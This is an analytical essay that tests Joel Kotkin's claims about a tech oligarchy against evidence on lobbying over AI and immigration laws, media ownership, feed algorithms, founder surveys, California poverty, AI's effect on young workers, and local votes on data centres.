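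| Dispute | What most of the companies wanted | What happened | Disagreement among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration bill, 2013 | More visas, weaker duties to hire Americans first | Senate passed it, House never voted | Musk and Sacks left Fwd.us over its advertisements |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Ten years without state regulation | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Anthropic opposed the ban |
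| California AI safety laws, 2024–25 | No binding state rules | Governor vetoed a strict bill, then signed a lighter one | Musk backed the first, Anthropic the second |
| New York AI safety law, 2025 | Defeat or weaken it | Governor signed it after cutting the fines | Rival super PACs later fought over its co-author |
| Federal AI law, autumn 2026 | One light national standard | Congress had not passed one before the midterms | Some companies wanted stricter rules |

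Fwd.us, the Zuckerberg-funded group that prompted Kotkin's first essay, had separate arms to lobby Democrats and Republicans. Musk and Sacks quit because some of its advertisements praised politicians for supporting oil drilling. The lobbyists got a Senate committee to relax the immigration bill's hiring rules for most tech companies, but the bill never became law.

The proposed ban on state AI laws was a clearer defeat for the industry. Minkin (2025), writing for Issue One, described it as "heavily backed by Big Tech", and eight large companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the six months when Congress was considering it. Trump gave the industry part of what it wanted that December, in an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws, and California's AI laws came into force a few weeks later, although Issue One calls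 the order a moratorium.

The industry had more success softening the state laws. California's first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms. Its replacement, SB 53, mainly requires them to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In New York, the legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the governor's changes reduced the maximum to $1 million.

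By 2026 the companies' demand for a single national standard had gained conditional support in Congress. A bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that at most a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs was expected before the elections.

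None of the five disputes produced the law most of the companies wanted. They were better at delaying and weakening laws they disliked. That is real power, but many American industries have it, and it falls well short of regularly winning.

The sample probably understates their influence, however. All five disputes were widely publicized, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business does best on issues that few voters follow. Privacy may support Kotkin's argument better. He complained in 2013 that tech companies were working to stop privacy bills, and at the end of 2025 the United States still had no general federal privacy law. Partisan disagreement over whether such a law should override the states' own rules also helped to block it.

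### Newspapers and magazines

Kotkin has long warned that tech owners are buying the press. In 2013, his first example was The New Republic, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes had bought. In July 2024, he listed it again with the Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post, The Atlantic and Time, calling such publications "progressive Pravdas" that survive on tech money.

The list was already out of date. Hughes had sold The New Republic in 2016 to Win McCormack, an Oregon publisher, two years after he replaced its editor and much of its staff resigned. Kotkin made similar mistakes in the 2017 essay, where he said that Microsoft owned MSNBC and Carlos Slim owned The New York Times. Microsoft had sold its stake in the MSNBC channel years earlier. Slim, a Mexican telecoms billionaire, was a large shareholder in the Times, but the Ochs-Sulzberger family elects most of its board through special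 shares.

The Atlantic opposes Trump, as Kotkin says, but it endorsed Hillary Clinton against him in 2016, the year before Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Steve Jobs, bought her majority stake. She may have chosen a magazine whose politics she already liked rather than changed what it prints. Time, which the Salesforce founder Marc Benioff and his wife bought in 2018, has reported the industry's failures. Its article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories.

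The Washington Post is the best evidence that an owner can change a newspaper. Jeff Bezos bought it in 2013 for $250 million and for a decade seemed to leave its opinion pages alone. In October 2024, days before the election, he stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and about 250,000 subscribers cancelled. The following February he told the opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets, and its editor resigned. A year later the paper laid off about a third of its staff. Patrick Soon-Shiong, the biotech billionaire who owns the Los Angeles Times, also blocked an endorsement of Harris in 2024. Kotkin was right that owners can interfere but wrong about which side they would help, since both papers were on the list of five "progressive Pravdas" he had published three months before the endorsements were blocked.

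Tech billionaires and their families have since bought much bigger outlets. Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter, now X, in 2022. David Ellison took over Paramount, which owns CBS, in 2025 with money from his father, Larry. Issue One lists Oracle and Andreessen Horowitz among the investors in TikTok's American business.

### What people see in their feeds

Kotkin thinks the platforms matter more than the newspapers. He wrote in 2019 that nearly two thirds of readers got their news through Facebook and Google. Surveys support a weaker claim. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 53% of American adults got news from social media at least sometimes. It found that 38% regularly got news on Facebook and 35% on YouTube, which Google owns, but many people use both. TikTok and Instagram each reached 20%. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey found that social and video platforms had overtaken television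 as a source of news in the United States, by 54% to 50%. Platforms are therefore as important as Kotkin feared, though people spread their attention across more of them.

He also argued that Google and other platforms favour their own politics in what they show people and remove groups they dislike. The Economist tested the first claim in 2019, using 175,000 links from Google's news results. It found that Google favoured outlets with a reputation for accuracy and, after accounting for that, found no bias against conservative outlets.

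The evidence on suspensions initially looks better for Kotkin, but it does not prove that Twitter was biased. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in Nature, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended by the following summer as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the Trump supporters had also posted many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality, so a neutral rule against misinformation would also have produced a gap. The study cannot show that Twitter applied its rules neutrally, either.

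The strongest recent evidence on feeds instead shows an algorithm favouring conservatives. In a 2023 experiment, published in Nature in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed and surveyed them again after seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made them about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. It also made them more critical of the criminal investigations into Trump. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news outlets. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

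That last result helps explain an earlier experiment at Meta with more than 23,000 Facebook users. Researchers gave a randomly chosen minority a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, and found no significant difference in political attitudes between them and those who kept the usual feed. Turning an algorithm off may not undo the influence it has already had.

Twitter's own researchers found a tilt similar to X's before Musk bought the company. They compared ordinary users with a randomly chosen group of nearly two million accounts that had no personalised ranking, and looked at posts by elected politicians in seven countries in 2020. In six of the seven, the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Musk's ownership can't explain that earlier tilt, and neither can the politics of Twitter's employees, who donated overwhelmingly to Democrats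 at the time.

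## Founder interviews, California and jobs

Kotkin's main evidence for what the oligarchs want comes from Greg Ferenstein, a journalist who once directed political coverage at the technology site TechCrunch. Kotkin has cited Ferenstein's research on 147 internet company founders in essays from 2018 to 2026, usually with the same quotation. The founders expected a growing share of wealth to come from "a smaller slice of very talented or original people", and everyone else to live on gig work and government aid.

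Kotkin says Ferenstein interviewed the 147 founders, but in City Journal Ferenstein describes an email poll. He emailed thousands of founders at random, using addresses from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and ended up with a sample of 147. He spoke separately to a few billionaires and other well-known figures. Ferenstein calls the forecast "the most common answer" and says it applies "over the (very) long run". Kotkin leaves out the time frame and says "most" of the founders believe it. The most common answer can come from well under half of the people asked, and Ferenstein gives no percentage.

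Even fewer founders, only 12 to 14, answered his questions about inequality, because he added them late. All of them thought that an economy paying people exactly what they contribute would be unequal. About eight of twelve expected the top tenth in such an economy to receive at least half of all income. By some estimates, the top tenth of Americans already receive more than 45% of income before tax.

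### From founders to oligarchs, and from forecasts to wishes

In *America is Moving Toward an Oligarchical Socialism*, Kotkin (2018) defines the tech oligarchy as "the people who run the five most capitalized firms on Wall Street". His next sentence cites the opinions of Ferenstein's founders as evidence of what those people think. A founder picked at random from a start-up database is very unlikely to run one of those firms.

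Ferenstein's conversations with billionaires give Kotkin's argument a little support. At a Brookings Institution event, published as *Silicon Valley's Influence on the Democratic Party* (2016), Ferenstein said most of the billionaires thought automation would eliminate most jobs. Kotkin also names Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar as supporters of a guaranteed income. But Musk spent the first months of 2025 leading Donald Trump's drive to cut federal spending, so support for a guaranteed income in principle is a poor predictor of how an owner uses political power.

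In Quillette, Kotkin also infers what founders want from what they expect, treating their forecast as a preview of the society they are trying to create. People often predict things they would rather avoid, but these founders are also building the machines, and some seem comfortable with the result. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote that he had become "an expert on how to increase economic inequality". Many founders told Ferenstein that they expected the new economy to bring most people prosperity and leisure.

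Kotkin overstates Ferenstein's findings when he writes in *Gavin Newsom's American Dystopia*, published in New Geography, that Ferenstein found "little interest in expanding property ownership or entrepreneurship". Ferenstein reported nearly the opposite about entrepreneurship. The founders thought everyone could try to start a business, though few would succeed. Altman told him that a basic income would let more people take the risk, and that the government should tax the winners heavily to pay for more of it.

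### Who would pay for oligarchical socialism

Under oligarchical socialism, the state would pay part of companies' labour costs. A driver who works through an app usually gets no health insurance or pension from the company. If the government provides health care, a rent subsidy and $500 or $1,000 a month, the driver can afford to keep working for low pay. Kotkin thinks the owners also see public spending as a way of "keeping the populist pitchforks away". He expects the middle class to pay for it through higher taxes.

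Whether the name fits the arrangement therefore depends on who pays. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year. If the richest founders paid most of that, as Altman suggested, their fortunes would shrink and the arrangement would not protect them very well. Kotkin assumes they would avoid the taxes, and he may be right, given how little tax some of their companies have paid.

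His doubts about upward mobility have some experimental support. Altman helped fund a trial that gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments led people to work one or two hours less a week and did not move them into better jobs. But the recipients knew the money would stop, so a permanent income might have different effects.

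### What technology entrepreneurs want

Ferenstein later helped run a much better survey, reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). In February 2017 the researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed on Crunchbase and received 691 replies, 603 of them from US citizens or residents. They also surveyed 1,152 party donors and 1,636 members of the public. Most of the entrepreneurs were millionaires, typically with companies of up to about 100 employees, so they were richer and more established than a random group of founders but still not Kotkin's oligarchs.

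Their views on redistribution were well to the left, with 83% supporting higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year and 82% favouring universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Their views on labour were closer to those of Republican donors. They mostly thought it was too hard to fire workers (82%) and wanted unions to have less influence (74%, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public).

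The researchers also asked people which of four combinations came closest to their own position.

| Position | Tech entrepreneurs | Democrats | Republicans | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, regulate business tightly | 18% | 54% | 29% | 32% |
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, don't regulate tightly | 60% | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly only | 3% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
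| Neither | 19% | 4% | 27% | 29% |

The entrepreneurs' favourite combination of views looks a lot like oligarchical socialism, so this survey is better evidence for Kotkin than the poll he repeatedly cites. Most people in every group would tax the wealthy to fund social programmes, but only about 21% of the entrepreneurs wanted tight regulation of business, compared with 60% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans.

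Self-interest does not fully explain that difference. When Broockman and colleagues asked whether Uber's higher fares at busy times were fair, 93% of the entrepreneurs said yes. They asked other respondents whether florists could fairly raise prices on holidays, and 96% of the entrepreneurs said yes, although most of the public disagreed. At Stanford, 57% of computer science students chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. People who already like markets seem to go into the industry, rather than changing their minds once they own a tech company. That matters less for Kotkin's argument than it might appear, because a union loses the same influence whether or not its opponents are sincere.

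The survey is less reassuring about the very rich, because its tax questions concerned people with high incomes. The largest owners hold most of their wealth in shares and owe no income tax on the gains until they sell, so an owner like Zuckerberg could support every tax in the questionnaire and pay little more. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein adds that 80% of the entrepreneurs would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth. He defends them against the charge of opportunism, and the site that published his article discloses donations from Google and Facebook.

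### California's poverty

Kotkin uses California, where he has lived for decades, as his main example of what the oligarchs' rule produces. In 2019 he wrote in Quillette that the state had the country's highest poverty rate after adjusting for costs, with eight million people in poverty, and that it was more unequal than Mexico. He added that nearly 30% of Silicon Valley's residents relied on public or private assistance.

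He was right about the ranking. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure counts benefits and taxes as well as earnings, and adjusts for local housing costs. On this measure, CalMatters' *California still No. 1 in poverty* (2019) reported an average California rate of 18.2% over three years, or about 7.3 million people. Santa Monica Daily Press' *California's Poverty Crisis* (2026) gives the latest rate as 17.8%, second only to Louisiana's. The Census Bureau (2025) put the national average at 12.7% for 2022 to 2024.

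The small fall since 2019 may not be real. The method changed in 2021, and in July 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) said it would reissue the figures for 2019 to 2024 because of errors in the poverty thresholds. Either way, California's position has changed little over seven years of enormous growth in the tech companies' value.

Kotkin's comparison with Mexico is weaker. It uses the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. California's figure in recent Census surveys is about 0.49, slightly above the national figure of about 0.48. These surveys count income before tax and leave out benefits such as food stamps. The usual figures for Mexico use income after tax, so the comparison overstates California's inequality relative to Mexico's.

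Wealth figures for Silicon Valley support Kotkin's point better than income figures for California do. San Jose State University's Silicon Valley Pain Index for 2025 reported that nine households held 15% of the region's wealth. Kotkin's figure of nearly 30% on assistance appears to come from the Silicon Valley Index, an annual report by the non-profit Joint Venture Silicon Valley, which estimates how many households earn too little to cover basic needs without help. That estimate does not count people enrolled in welfare programmes, and it reflects high costs as much as low pay.

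### How much of it is the tech industry's doing

Housing costs explain most of California's unusual position on poverty. Contreras and Davis (2026) report in *The overlooked geography of American poverty* that the state's supplemental poverty rate for 2023 to 2025 was 7.1 percentage points above its official rate, which ignores local costs. Louisiana, by contrast, has a high rate even on the official measure. Many Californians would not count as poor if they earned the same money in a cheaper state.

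The tech industry contributes to those costs because a company that hires thousands of well-paid engineers brings in people who can outbid other residents for homes. Rents rise when local rules stop builders from adding enough housing to meet the demand. Kotkin himself blamed such rules in the 2013 essay, writing that "smart growth" policies had priced middle-class employees out of the area around Palo Alto and that restricted supply had raised the value of the oligarchs' own houses.

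When housing costs rise, the owners' homes gain value, but their companies have to pay higher salaries. At the 2016 Brookings event, Ferenstein predicted that this would lead tech companies to fight restrictions on building height and density. In 2019, Google, Facebook and Apple pledged a combined $4.5 billion towards housing in California. Kotkin objects that the companies favour rented apartments over the suburban houses he thinks families want. But either kind of housing would probably help renters struggling with current prices.

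Washington State is home to Amazon and Microsoft, but its supplemental poverty rate has usually been below the national average. So a powerful tech industry doesn't always bring poverty as high as California's, and California's own policies must explain part of the difference.

Federal policy also affects California's poverty rate. The Denver Gazette's *Despite improvement, California again has highest poverty rate in US* (2025) reports that pandemic aid helped push the rate down to a record low of 11%, and that it was back up to 18.9% by 2023. Tech fortunes grew rapidly while the aid lasted, so poverty can fall sharply without any reduction in the owners' wealth. Kotkin might reply that he fears exactly this arrangement, in which government aid reduces poverty while the owners keep their wealth.

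He also blames climate policy. In the Spiked essay, Kotkin cited a study that put average summer electricity bills at $250 a month in wealthy, coastal Marin County and about twice that in Madera, a poorer, hotter inland county. California's electricity prices are now nearly double the national average. In 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office attributed this partly to climate programmes, including rooftop solar subsidies, but also to the cost of preventing wildfires and paying for the damage they cause. Tech owners supported some of the programmes, but electricity is a much smaller expense than rent for most poor households.

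### Whether the middle class is declining

Kotkin presents California as an early version of a national decline in the middle class. Kling, in Econlib, called that decline disputed. Russ Roberts, for example, argues that comparing income groups in different years can mislead, because the people in each group change. Studies that follow the same people over time tend to find larger gains for those who started out poor.

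Pew Research Center figures can support either side. Pew found in 2024 that the share of Americans living in middle-income households had fallen from 61% in 1971 to 51% in 2023. The upper-income share rose from 11% to 19%, and the lower-income share from 27% to 30%, so the middle class shrank mostly because the group above it grew. Kotkin could point out that middle-income households' share of all income fell much further, from 62% to 43%, though this shows that they fell behind richer households, not that they became poor.

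More recently, Horsley and Lang (2026), in *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025*, report gains for the average family, but one good year is weak evidence of a trend over decades. Any serious evidence for serfdom would have to come from what happens to work next.

### AI and young workers

In June 2026, Kotkin wrote that AI had made the founders' forecast "ever more probable". He pointed to high unemployment among recent computer science graduates and to layoffs of nearly half the employees at Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company. Three months earlier, he had suggested in *When the AI Revolution is Over* (2026) that the skilled trades might be the only jobs left.

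American data give some support to his worry about people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This figure is the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be about 19% if their peers' employment grew by 10% while their own fell by 11%. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which differs greatly from Kotkin's conclusion.

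Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, where AI is unlikely to be the cause. In France, the Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total employment. This would make sense if French employers were hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff, but the Canadian findings suggest that a weak job market can look similar.

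None of these studies tests the forecast directly, which would require measuring whether income is moving to a talented few and whether more people are living on gig work and benefits. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in November 2026, found that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. So far, the economy seems to be replacing office jobs with other jobs. But the founders were talking about the very long run, and AI is improving quickly, so it would be rash to treat three years of data as a refutation.

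### Public opinion and data centres

Kotkin thought in 2013 that popularity protected the oligarchs. He wrote that 72% of Americans felt positively about the tech industry, compared with 30% for banking and 20% for oil and gas. He named no pollster, but the numbers appear to come from a 2011 Gallup survey that asked about the "computer industry".

By June 2026 Kotkin was describing widespread hostility. He cited Pew as finding that barely 10% of Americans saw social media in a positive light, and YouGov as finding that more than twice as many disliked Jeff Bezos as liked him. The Pew figure matches a 2020 survey in which 10% said social media had a mostly positive effect on the way things were going in the country and 64% said a mostly negative one. If that is his source, it predates the AI boom. Pew also asked a different question from Gallup, and someone can like their laptop but think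 Facebook is bad for the country. Opinion has probably turned against the owners, but these surveys can't show how far.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They sided against the industry on nearly every one, according to Political Wire's report of a CNBC count. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere had complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

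The companies lost these votes, which are closer to Dahl's test than most national disputes because the companies and the voters wanted different things and the result was public. But campaigners are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many residents already object, so the votes are not a fair sample of the places where companies want to build.

The votes also complicate Kotkin's account of how interests diverge. He argued in 2013 and 2015 that tech owners could ignore the price of electricity. AI has since made them some of the largest users of electricity, and they now want plentiful power as much as steelmakers did. Their interests conflict with those of households because both need the same electricity, and residents fear having to pay for the new power plants and lines.

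The mobility Kotkin described earlier still limits what the voters won, since a company that loses in one town can look for another. State legislatures could also overrule the towns, much as AI companies have asked Congress to overrule the states.
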